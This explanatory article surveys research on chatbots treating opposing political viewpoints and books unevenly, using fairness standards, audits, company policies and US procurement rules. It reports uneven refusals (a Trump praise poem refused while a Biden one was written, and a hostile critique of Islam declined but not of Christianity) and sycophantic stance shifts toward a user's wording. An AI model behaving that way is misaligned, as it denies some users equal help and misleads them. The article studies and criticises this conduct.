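# Uneven treatment of contested viewpoints by chatbots

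## What it means for a chatbot to treat two sides differently

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made chatbots popular; Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google, work similarly. People ask chatbots about immigration, abortion and taxes, and about books that take sides on them. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users complained that it favoured one side of American politics, and researchers have been testing that claim since. Their evidence is heavily American, and most of it concerns issues and politicians, with much less about books.

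### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two stages of building a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of internet text, and picks up grammar, facts and some of the text's biases. In fine-tuning, human reviewers rate sample answers under written guidelines, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and the model generalises from those ratings to requests nobody foresaw. Employees therefore don't write the chatbot's answer to a question about immigration. OpenAI adds that its guidelines forbid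 reviewers to favour any political group, and that any bias which emerges anyway is a bug.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six open training datasets and sorted the documents by political leaning. Only about one in twenty pre-training documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors from 1.66 to 6.29. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the text correlated with the positions of the models trained on it, at 0.88 on average. One of the eight was restrictive migration policy, which most of the models opposed. Eight issues is a small sample, and the researchers stress that a correlation does not show that the text caused the positions.

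*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) points to fine-tuning as the source of the slant. It compares how models from seven developers answer questions about rival countries before and after fine-tuning. In six of the seven, fine-tuning moved answers toward the developer's own country or region. But in the one model family that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage of training, the direction of the slant was already present before fine-tuning. The two studies cover different subjects, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Some of the apparent neutrality of early-stage models may also be noise, since these models follow instructions badly and answer inconsistently. How much each stage contributes seems unsettled.

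A third influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and apps in *System Prompts*. The company revises them from time to time, and they do not apply to the programming interface that developers use. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a version from that year that instructed Claude to help people express widely held views even where it disagreed, and then to follow up with "a discussion of broader perspectives". An auditor who tests only the programming interface would miss the effect of such an instruction.

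A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Brookings' *The politics of AI* gives an example from April 2023, when one version of ChatGPT sometimes answered "Support" and sometimes "Not support" to the statement that prosecutors should prosecute shoplifters. Answers also change with small differences in wording, updates to the model, and anything users have revealed about themselves.

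### Two invented books

Consider two invented books. *Room for Millions* argues that a rich country should admit many more immigrants than it does now, and *A Smaller Intake* argues that it should admit far fewer. Suppose for now that they are equally accurate and equally well argued, although real pairs of books may not be.

Suppose one book, *Room for Millions*, argues for more immigration and another, *A Smaller Intake*, argues for less. A chatbot asked for one good book on immigration might recommend the first nine times in ten, which is a difference in endorsement. When asked about each book in turn, it might call the first "influential" and the second "controversial, with figures that many economists dispute", which is a difference in caveats. It might give six paragraphs to the first book's argument and evidence and two sentences to the second's. It might end its summary of the second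 with the case for more immigration, but add no opposing case to its summary of the first. Or it might write a glowing review of one on request and refuse to write one of the other.

These differences need not run together. A chatbot could recommend *A Smaller Intake* more often and still hang more warnings on it. For that reason a treatment asymmetry, meaning a systematic difference in how a chatbot handles comparable works or requests from opposite sides, always belongs to a stated measure. For a measure *m*, it is the average score for one side minus the average score for the other:

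$$A_m = \bar{s}_m(\text{more immigration}) - \bar{s}_m(\text{less immigration})$$

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about each book in fifty wordings and counts the caveats in every answer. If answers about *Room for Millions* average 0.6 caveats and answers about *A Smaller Intake* average 1.8, the asymmetry is −1.2 caveats per answer. Here a negative number means *Room for Millions* was treated more favourably, but it would mean the opposite if the auditor were counting recommendations.

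An average can also hide uneven treatment on individual topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, largely because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. Similarly, a chatbot that is equally hard on the restrictionist immigration book and a book in favour of gun control will average near zero, even though both authors have grounds for complaint. A chatbot that refuses every request also scores zero.

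The formula does not show whether a difference in treatment is justified. Bias is the part of an asymmetry that relevant differences between the works do not justify. If *A Smaller Intake* had misquoted its main statistics, extra warnings about them would be an asymmetry but not a bias.

### Lean, sycophancy and plain error

People often confuse treatment asymmetry with a model's lean, which is the side its stated or implied positions favor. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as a pattern of expressed positions. They avoid the phrase "political bias" because it implies distance from a neutral point, which nobody has managed to define. Comparing how a model treats two books avoids the need for a neutral point, but someone still has to judge which differences between the books are relevant.

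A chatbot can lean towards one side without treating the two sides differently. It might say that immigration should rise when a user presses it, and still summarise a book for immigration and a book against it at equal length, with equal care and the same number of warnings. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of a person who hates cats but is not biased against them, because that person dislikes all animals equally.

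Asymmetry can occur without any declared lean, too. Phan and colleagues gave a model then near the front of the field, GPT-5.5, the same hostile request about two religions. For Christianity it produced a ten-point indictment. For Islam it declined "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with many qualifications, and in neither answer did it take an overt political position. That is one chosen example, but the researchers ran dozens of paired topics, and no leading model in their comparison reached 50 percent on their measure of even rhetoric. (The percentage averages a three-point rating that another language model assigns, so it is not the share of fair answers.)

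Sycophancy is a shift toward whatever the user presumably wants to hear. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put the same policy questions to ten models in two vocabularies, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the models' stance moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale toward the side that tends to use the words in the question. Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three commercial ones. The paired terms do not mean exactly the same thing, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the movement may be a reasonable reply to a slightly different question.

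Suppose that users who write "illegal immigrants" get a warm account of *A Smaller Intake* and users who write "undocumented migrants" get an equally warm account of *Room for Millions*. If the two groups are the same size, the chatbot is very sycophantic but has zero asymmetry overall. An auditor who used only one of the two terms would report an asymmetry, and an auditor who used only the other would report the opposite one.

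Chatbots also make ordinary errors. In its early months, ChatGPT named four different people as the record holder for crossing the English Channel on foot, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*. Nobody has ever walked across the Channel, and no political side gains from the mistake. A wrong publication date for *Room for Millions* would be a similar error. Errors amount to uneven treatment only if they happen more often, or do more damage, on one side, as they would if the chatbot kept inventing retractions for *A Smaller Intake*.

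### The poems about Trump and Biden

In early 2023, Twitter users shared screenshots in which ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden, then president, but refused to write one praising Donald Trump. Semafor reported that one tweet about the two answers drew 29 million views. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI but had since cut ties with it, called the matter "a serious concern".

The refusal was real. AllSides' *Biased AI?* recounts that an editor at the site, which rates news outlets for political slant, opened a new account on January 31 and got the same result. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reports that Fox News Digital reproduced the refusal too. But The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* noted at the time that some users easily got a Trump poem by changing the wording a little. Brookings could still reproduce the refusal in mid-April with a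 plainer request, for a poem "about" each man, but it was gone when Brookings tried again in early May.

ChatGPT's stated reasons do not explain why it refused to write a poem about Trump but not one about Biden. In the AllSides test, it cited Trump's association with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". In the exchange described in USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), it wrote that it was not programmed to produce partisan content, and in the Daily Beast's, that it could not have feelings about any specific person. The last two reasons would apply equally to a Biden poem, and AllSides argued that the first would too. Semafor's sources inside OpenAI could not explain the refusal either, and denied that any rule or training had singled out Trump. One guess was that reviewers had marked down all incendiary answers, and that so much online text about Trump is incendiary that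 the model had learned to avoid his name.

If that guess is right, the asymmetry was real but had little to do with party. Trump and Biden differ in many ways besides party, and comparing only the two of them cannot show which difference mattered. It leaves open, for example, whether Mitt Romney would have got a poem. AllSides tried a few more names and still could not tell what determined the chatbot's response. It warned in its article that a sample of two gives only a tiny understanding.

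Selective sharing of screenshots makes the problem worse. If a chatbot randomly refuses one in five requests for a praise poem, and a thousand people each try the pair once, about 160 will see it refuse Trump and praise Biden, and about 160 will see the reverse. Which of those screenshots spread depends on who is angry. The repeat tests make chance a poor explanation of the 2023 case, but a reader who saw only the tweet couldn't have known that. To estimate an asymmetry between the parties, a tester would need to ask about many politicians from each, of similar rank and notoriety, word the request several ways, repeat the runs, and date the results. Companies now run large sets of matched pairs themselves, and Anthropic has reported results since February 2025.

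### The trouble with political quizzes

Researchers who wanted more systematic evidence than screenshots often used questionnaires. A popular one was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one.

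After a widely reported paper used the 62 questions to conclude that ChatGPT sided with Democrats, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (AI Snake Oil, 2023). When they put the questions to ChatGPT directly, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 84 percent of them, and the free version on 53 percent. When told to pick an option, both gave a direct answer about 80 percent of the time. The paper had tested an older model with a still more restrictive prompt, and its result depended on the order of the questions. Flipping the order made the model mostly agree with Republicans. Their broader objection to testing chatbots with multiple-choice questions was that "this is not how users interact with them".

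Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the use of the Political Compass test on chatbots. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had forced the model to choose an answer. When not forced, several models gave no usable answer, so the researchers tried escalating threats, up to "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". Trivial rewordings, such as asking how the model "perceives" a proposition instead of telling it to state its opinion, moved GPT-3.5 further across the compass than the distance between Biden and Trump. When the researchers asked two models for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, one switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions and the other on 23.

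Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass through every rewording of the multiple-choice question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026), which averaged over 300 set-ups in 14 languages, places most of eight newer models there too, but finds that phrasing, language and answer format still shift the coordinates. A cautious reading is that the quizzes give some evidence of the direction of a model's lean and little of its size. They don't test how a model treats each side. For example, no item on the Political Compass requires a summary of *A Smaller Intake*.

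Later evidence on what users actually ask mostly supports the critics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million publicly available conversations and found politics in 3.9 percent of them. Of the political messages, 64.7 percent sought information or an explanation, 13 percent wanted help with writing, and 9.4 percent contained opinion or argument. Users had agreed to release these conversations or chosen to share them, so private use may differ.

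One response is to build tests from real requests. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each in three framings, with 3,916 templates from actual conversations to make about 2.5 million writing requests. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, extended the approach to requests for information and opinion, on immigration among other topics, and compared templated prompts with freer ones that a language model wrote from real examples. Human judges found the templated prompts less lifelike, and language models identified them even more readily. The two kinds of prompt also gave different estimates of the same model's stance, most visibly when the user was supposed to be neutral, because the phrase inserted into the template pushed the answer to one side.

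## What would count as fair treatment

Even with realistic prompts, an auditor needs a rule for judging whether the answers are fair. People who argue about chatbots use at least four such rules, often without noticing which one they have picked. The rules lead to the same judgment on many ordinary questions but to different judgments on climate change, vaccines and badly researched books.

### Four standards

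The simplest standard is equal treatment. An auditor writes a matched pair of requests, alike except for the side they concern, and a fair chatbot answers both equally well. In the earlier notation, the asymmetry $A_m$ should be close to zero for every measure *m* that matters, such as length, caveats or refusals. Choosing the measures takes judgement. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) points out that models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to appear at the same place in both answers, while an auditor who compared only length would miss a difference in persuasiveness.

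Equal treatment assumes that the two requests are alike, and often they aren't. The obvious counterpart to "argue that the minimum wage should rise" is "argue that it should fall", but most opponents of a rise would leave the wage where it is. Equal treatment also assumes that both sides deserve the same answer, which is doubtful if a chatbot is asked about two opposing books and only one misquotes its statistics. A defender could instead ask the chatbot to apply the same rule to both, such as "check every statistic and flag the wrong ones", which would give the book with the misquoted statistics more caveats. That standard is more plausible than equal outcomes but much harder to audit. Equal outcomes can be checked by counting caveats, but a chatbot that checks one side's figures more strictly will still seem to follow the rule.

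The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011, borrowing the name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, someone answers questions as if they belonged to a side they reject, and real members of that side try to pick out the impostor. The test-taker passes if the judges do no better than chance. Anthropic uses a looser form, which asks the chatbot to describe each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support".

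The test assumes that adherents are the best judges of their own view. They probably are, but they aren't necessarily good judges of the facts behind it. Readers who trust a false statistic will accept a summary that repeats it and may reject one that corrects it. The test also assumes that each side has a single view, but an economist worried about wages and a traditionalist worried about national culture might each reject the other's case against immigration. And a good description isn't enough for fairness, since a chatbot could describe both invented books perfectly and still recommend *Room for Millions* nine times out of ten.

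Another approach is to give each claim coverage in proportion to the evidence for it. If $w_i$ is the weight of evidence for claim *i*, its share of the answer is

$$c_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence is a response to what *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls "both-sidesism", where a chatbot presents a weak view as the equal of a strong one and so misleads readers about its credibility. This standard works only where evidence bears on the question, and no experiment can show whether a country should put its own citizens first. It also needs an impartial judge of the evidence, and if the chatbot is the judge, any slant in its judgement will affect the answer. It is also doubtful that length should be proportional to evidence. A claim with one percent of the evidence would get three words in a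 300-word answer, when most readers would be better off with a clear statement of the claim and two sentences on why it is wrong. It makes more sense to ask that the chatbot's expressed confidence match the evidence.

The same formula works for opinion if $w_i$ is the share of people who hold view *i*, which an auditor can look up in a survey. But this treats popularity as a reason to present a view, even though majorities make mistakes and new ideas start with few supporters. Someone also has to choose which population to survey. Experts are the natural choice on factual questions because their opinion tends to follow the evidence, but their training gives them no special authority on moral questions, and a profession may lean to one side.

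Under any of these standards, someone has to decide which views to consider. Fisher and colleagues discuss "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting every reasonable viewpoint. They note that the political philosopher John Rawls, who supplied the phrase, left "reasonable" vague on purpose.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the standards to four disputes and one awkward book.

| Case | Equal treatment | Ideological Turing Test | Proportion to evidence | Proportion to opinion |
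|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the top tax rate rise? | Equal help with both cases | Each case in its supporters' terms | A verdict on revenue and work, none on how much equality matters | Near even, tilted toward the more popular side |
| Should abortion be legal? | Equal help with both cases | Each case in its supporters' terms | No verdict on the moral question | Depends on the country and the year |
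| Do humans cause climate change? | Equal help with both cases | The doubters' case as doubters make it | Almost entirely yes | Experts: almost entirely yes. Public: a sizeable share for doubt |
| Are vaccines safe? | Equal warnings on books for and against | The worry as worried parents describe it | Yes, with rare side effects named | Mostly yes |
| A book with reasonable values and wrong statistics | Equal warnings, or an equal check on every book | A summary its author accepts, possibly errors included | Warnings about the statistics only | No bearing on the errors |

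On taxes, the standards give nearly the same result. If polls split 60 to 40, a 500-word answer that followed them would give one side 300 words and the other 200, instead of 250 each.

Abortion is a harder case because evidence can correct medical claims, such as the false claim that abortion causes breast cancer, but can't settle the moral status of a fetus. Public opinion is an unstable standard. In 1983 about two thirds of Irish voters backed constitutional protection for the unborn, and in 2018 about two thirds voted to remove it. A chatbot that followed Irish opinion would have reversed its emphasis between those dates, although the moral arguments had changed much less. The Ideological Turing Test is more useful here because it rules out descriptions that the people described would reject, such as "they want to control women" for opponents of abortion or "they don't care about babies"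 for supporters of legal abortion.

These standards differ most on climate change. Suppose that 97 percent of climate scientists and 60 percent of the public think human activity is the main cause of recent warming. In a 500-word answer, doubters would get 250 words under an even split, 200 in proportion to public opinion and 15 in proportion to expert opinion. The Ideological Turing Test sets no word count, and it doesn't always conflict with the evidence. Doubters can accept the sentence "Doubters argue that natural cycles explain most of the warming," and it asserts nothing false. The test and the evidence conflict when the chatbot adds that the argument fails.

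A chatbot has to weigh the evidence on vaccines for each claim rather than for each side. Some COVID-19 vaccines cause heart inflammation in rare cases, mostly in young men, so a book that calls vaccines perfectly harmless deserves a correction too. The stakes also differ from those of a tax dispute, because a parent who trusts the wrong book may leave a child unprotected. None of the four standards takes harm into account, so whether it justifies extra warnings is a separate judgement.

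Suppose *A Smaller Intake* argues, reasonably, that a country may put its present citizens first, but supports this with a table that gives three times the true cost of immigration. A chatbot that had to give each side the same number of caveats would have to drop its warning about the table or invent one for *Room for Millions*. One that judged views by their popularity would ignore the table. One that judged them by evidence would flag the table, but would have no guidance on the moral argument.

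The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* suggests that chatbots separate empirical claims from value judgements and give answers of the form "if X is what you value". Evidence would then be the test for the empirical claims, and the Ideological Turing Test would be the test for the moral arguments. The two can seldom be separated perfectly. For example, whether to count the schooling of immigrants' children as a cost, when those children will later pay taxes, is partly a question of values.

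*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets different rules for different kinds of request. If a user asks for an argument for one side, the neutral response is to write it, not refuse. If a question contains a false premise, the chatbot should correct it "without overcorrecting", and if the user asks a "should" question, it should give a balanced answer without steering them. Senior experts wrote these rules, which resemble the editorial norms of news organisations and government agencies. The paper does not present them as the only possible definition of neutrality. They seem more workable than a single standard, but a grader must first classify each request, and people on opposite sides may disagree about which premises are false.

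### The argument that neutrality is undefined

The objection that Aldahoul and colleagues make to the phrase "political bias" starts from statistics, where bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias puts a neutral position in place of the truth:

$$b = x - n$$

A model's bias is the difference between its position and the neutral one, so we can't measure it without defining the neutral position. That definition affects the direction of the measured bias as well as its size. For example, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), a model at −0.1 leans left if neutral means the midpoint between the parties, at 0. The same model leans right if neutral means the position of the typical voter and that voter is at −0.2.

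Fisher and colleagues doubt that a better choice of *n* exists, because moderate views are also political positions and neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on Rawls to distinguish neutrality of procedure (the rule appeals to no contested moral view), of aim (nobody intends to favour a side) and of effect (no side gains in practice). According to the paper, Rawls held that no institution can satisfy all three together, and that neutrality of effect is impossible.

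Fisher and colleagues also think that neutrality of effect is hard to assess, because outcomes are uncertain, and that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. Effects may be easier to test for chatbots than this suggests. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. When they instructed the model to argue one side, attitudes moved over ten percentage points further than in unsteered conversations. They found no persuasive effect in unsteered conversations, and their estimate ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. But having no effect is not always the right goal, because a good answer should change the mind of someone who believes a falsehood about vaccines.

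A related complaint is that the middle position favours the status quo. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. In their example, a chatbot is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies only that the current share is 30 percent. Some readers will take that as approval of the figure. A more serious example is American slavery in the 1850s, when a common middle position between abolishing it and extending it was to leave it alone where it already existed.

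The complaint doesn't always hold. If the top tax rate is 37 percent, one party wants 45 and the other wants 35, the midpoint is 40, which is a tax rise. The complaint also applies more to chatbots that recommend the middle than to chatbots that treat both sides alike, since a chatbot that writes equally strong essays for and against abolition isn't recommending a compromise. But it is still partly right, because someone has to choose the two sides and will usually choose the established ones. A chatbot that gives *Room for Millions* and *A Smaller Intake* equal space may never mention a book that argues for abolishing border controls.

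### Measuring without a neutral point

Comparing two treatments gets around the missing neutral point, and the earlier formula shows why. Suppose some correct level of caveats *n* exists, the same for both books, and nobody knows it. It drops out of the comparison:

$$(\bar{s}_{\text{more}} - n) - (\bar{s}_{\text{less}} - n) = \bar{s}_{\text{more}} - \bar{s}_{\text{less}}$$

This works for measuring an asymmetry. It does less for measuring bias, because the correct level may differ between the books. If *J* is the justified part of the asymmetry, bias is the rest:

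$$B_m = A_m - J_m$$

In the earlier example, the asymmetry was −1.2 because *A Smaller Intake* drew more caveats. If the false table justifies one extra caveat, *J* is −1.0 and the chatbot is too hard on the book by 0.2 caveats. An auditor who thinks the risk of the book stirring up hostility to immigrants justifies another half a caveat would set *J* at −1.5 and conclude that the chatbot is too soft on it by 0.3. This reverses the direction of the bias, as moving the neutral point did.

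Comparing treatments reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it. The auditor can ask whether a particular table is wrong, which a fact-checker can often answer, without having to locate the centre of politics as a whole. Fair-minded auditors may never agree on whether a risk of hostility should count. Equal scores can also hide equally bad answers. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that when Fisher and colleagues tested nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusing to answer scored perfectly on safety and poorly on usefulness.

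Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". This is a sensible fallback, because an auditor can often tell which of two chatbots is more even-handed without defining perfect neutrality, just as people could tell which of two rooms was warmer before anyone had located absolute zero.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI aim for

Anthropic's main aim is for Claude to treat opposing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". It wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test by making the best case for "most viewpoints" on request. It also wants Claude to be factually accurate and to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. This last condition makes fair treatment depend partly on how opinion is distributed, though Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus counts. Developers who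 build on the programming interface may configure Claude to reflect their own values.

Even treatment can conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's graders look for similar strength of evidence in both halves of a matched pair of responses, one for each side. The evidence about the causes of climate change isn't equally strong on both sides, so a model could only meet that standard by weakening one essay or exaggerating in the other. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, which concerns the model's apparent lean rather than its treatment of each side. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

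OpenAI aims for objectivity by default. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. Selective coverage is a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. The model may copy a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same whatever the slant of the question.

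OpenAI's grader scores each answer from 0, perfectly objective, to 1, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard score above 0. Aldahoul and colleagues object to measuring distance from an undefined neutral point, but most of OpenAI's scale doesn't depend on such a point. For example, a grader can detect scare quotes around a user's phrase without locating the political centre. Selective coverage is an exception, because the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. In effect, OpenAI asks for balance among legitimate views and relies on evidence or consensus to exclude the rest.

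OpenAI sets out its rules in a public document called the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules that include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are defaults that users can change. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the line that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", which means a chatbot cannot treat viewpoints equally just by declining to discuss them.

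Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for not being transparent about how they developed their tests. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers only language models that federal agencies buy, and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private products. Agencies may buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty, which amounts to treating viewpoints in proportion to the evidence. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as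 DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless a user prompts for them or can readily see them.

The neutrality principle mostly concerns what developers intend. A slant that came from the training text, without anyone intending it, doesn't obviously breach the rule on developers. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about deliberate judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. One of the order's examples does concern equal treatment, since it involves a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. But the only dogma the order names belongs to one side of American politics, and Brookings objects that the order defines it very broadly, to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a user asks for an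 explanation of a book on systemic racism, a model that gives one in terms the book's author would accept should be safe, but the order gives little guidance on answers that use the concept unprompted.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the implementing guidance on December 11, 2025. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". New contracts must require compliance, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. At a minimum, vendors must supply a usage policy, a description of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for bias tests, for example with matched pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Digital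 Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force until December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have turned the principles into noticeably different contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a clause under which a system may not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is an equal-treatment standard, and much of the clause applies even to unintended slant. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible. The clause also requires factual accuracy but doesn't explain what to do when accuracy conflicts with equal treatment. For example, if denial of human-caused warming counts as a "viewpoint",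 an accurate model disfavours it.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted an AI contract clause that banned intentional ideological judgements. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* objected that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, and technology companies criticised a revised draft over the summer. The final clause drops the ban and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, which is again a standard of proportion to evidence. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19,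 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow, according to its *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

One day later, the Pentagon issued a memo that restores the emphasis on neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo makes compliance with both of the order's principles mandatory and supplies template contract language that each branch can adapt. A company that sells one model across the government may therefore have to ensure equal treatment of viewpoints under an Energy Department contract but mainly factual accuracy under the GSA clause.

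## Which books, authors and parties a chatbot recommends

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for ten good books on immigration, and it lists seven that argue for more immigration and three that argue for less. Whether the list favours one side depends on which books were available. If half of them argue for more immigration and half for less, the list over-represents the case for more by 20 percentage points. If the split is 70 to 30, the list matches it exactly. An audit of recommendations therefore needs a baseline, the share each side would have if the chatbot favoured neither.

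Judging whether a chatbot's recommendations favor one side requires more than one list, because ten books drawn at random from a large, evenly divided collection will include seven or more from the same side about a third of the time.

### Three baselines for a reading list

An auditor could take the baseline from the books that exist, the books that sell or the books that experts rate highly. Kalra and Daniil (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compare recommendations with a baseline by dividing one share by the other:

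$$\text{exposure ratio} = \frac{\text{share of recommendations}}{\text{share of baseline}}$$

A ratio above 1 means over-representation. The ratio was used for themes in fiction, but it works equally well for political sides. The table applies it to the list above, using invented baselines.

| Baseline | Share for more immigration | Share of the list | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles in print | 50% | 70% | 1.40 |
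| Copies sold | 40% | 70% | 1.75 |
| Titles experts rate highly | 80% | 70% | 0.88 |

The same list favours more immigration by the first two baselines and less immigration by the third.

Baselines for real books can also differ this much, depending on whether one counts titles or ratings. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation*, studied ratings that members of an international book-exchange site had posted by 2004. American citizens wrote about 36 percent of the titles, but those titles received 55.3 percent of the ratings. A list with half its books by Americans would over-represent them relative to their share of titles and under-represent them relative to their share of ratings.

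Each baseline has a weakness. A count of titles gives a self-published pamphlet the same weight as a standard work. Sales reflect marketing and, sometimes, bulk buying by political groups. Expert ratings come closest to what someone asking for a "good" book wants, but the experts may lean to one side, and economists and sociologists might choose different books. An auditor would do best to report all three, because a skew that appears against every baseline is much harder to dismiss than one that depends on which baseline is used.

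### Picking posts from a fixed pool

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of an unknown collection by supplying their own, made up of social media posts rather than books. They sampled 5,000 posts from each of three platforms (Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit). In each trial, they showed a model 100 posts from one platform and asked for the ten best. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with six instructions, and ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and instruction. The models picked 54,000 posts in total. The paper's figure of 540,000 simulated selections is the number of posts they were shown.

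The models saw only the first 200 characters of each post's text, with no names or like counts. The shortest instruction was "Rank these posts." The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, draw likes and comments, inform people, or provoke debate. Every version then told the model to rank the posts by relevance, without specifying what they should be relevant to.

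The researchers could estimate authors' politics only on Twitter/X, where users write short biographies. Two small language models read each author's biography, if there was one, and up to 20 posts, then each chose a political label on a left-to-right scale. If the models disagreed, they tried again with more posts, and if they still disagreed, the author was counted as unknown. Of the 279 authors, 43.4 percent were labelled right-leaning, 17.9 percent left-leaning, and 36.6 percent unknown.

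Left-leaning authors made up 17.9 percent of the pool and, on average, about 27 percent of the recommendations, a rise of 9.0 points. Right-leaning authors' share fell by 4.2 points, from 43.4 to about 39 percent. Pagan and colleagues write that the recommendations "systematically invert the platform's political composition", which overstates the average result, since the recommendations still included more right-leaning authors than left-leaning ones. All three models over-represented left-leaning authors, and Claude under-represented right-leaning authors the most.

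The results varied widely with the instruction given to the models. The left gained 16.7 points when the models looked for posts that would provoke debate and 14.4 points when they were simply told to rank posts, but the gain disappeared when they looked for posts that would go viral. Right-leaning authors lost most, 12.4 points, when the models looked for informative posts, and gained 3.6 points when the models looked for posts that would draw likes and comments. The bare instruction to rank was therefore far from the most even-handed, though an auditor might have expected it to be.

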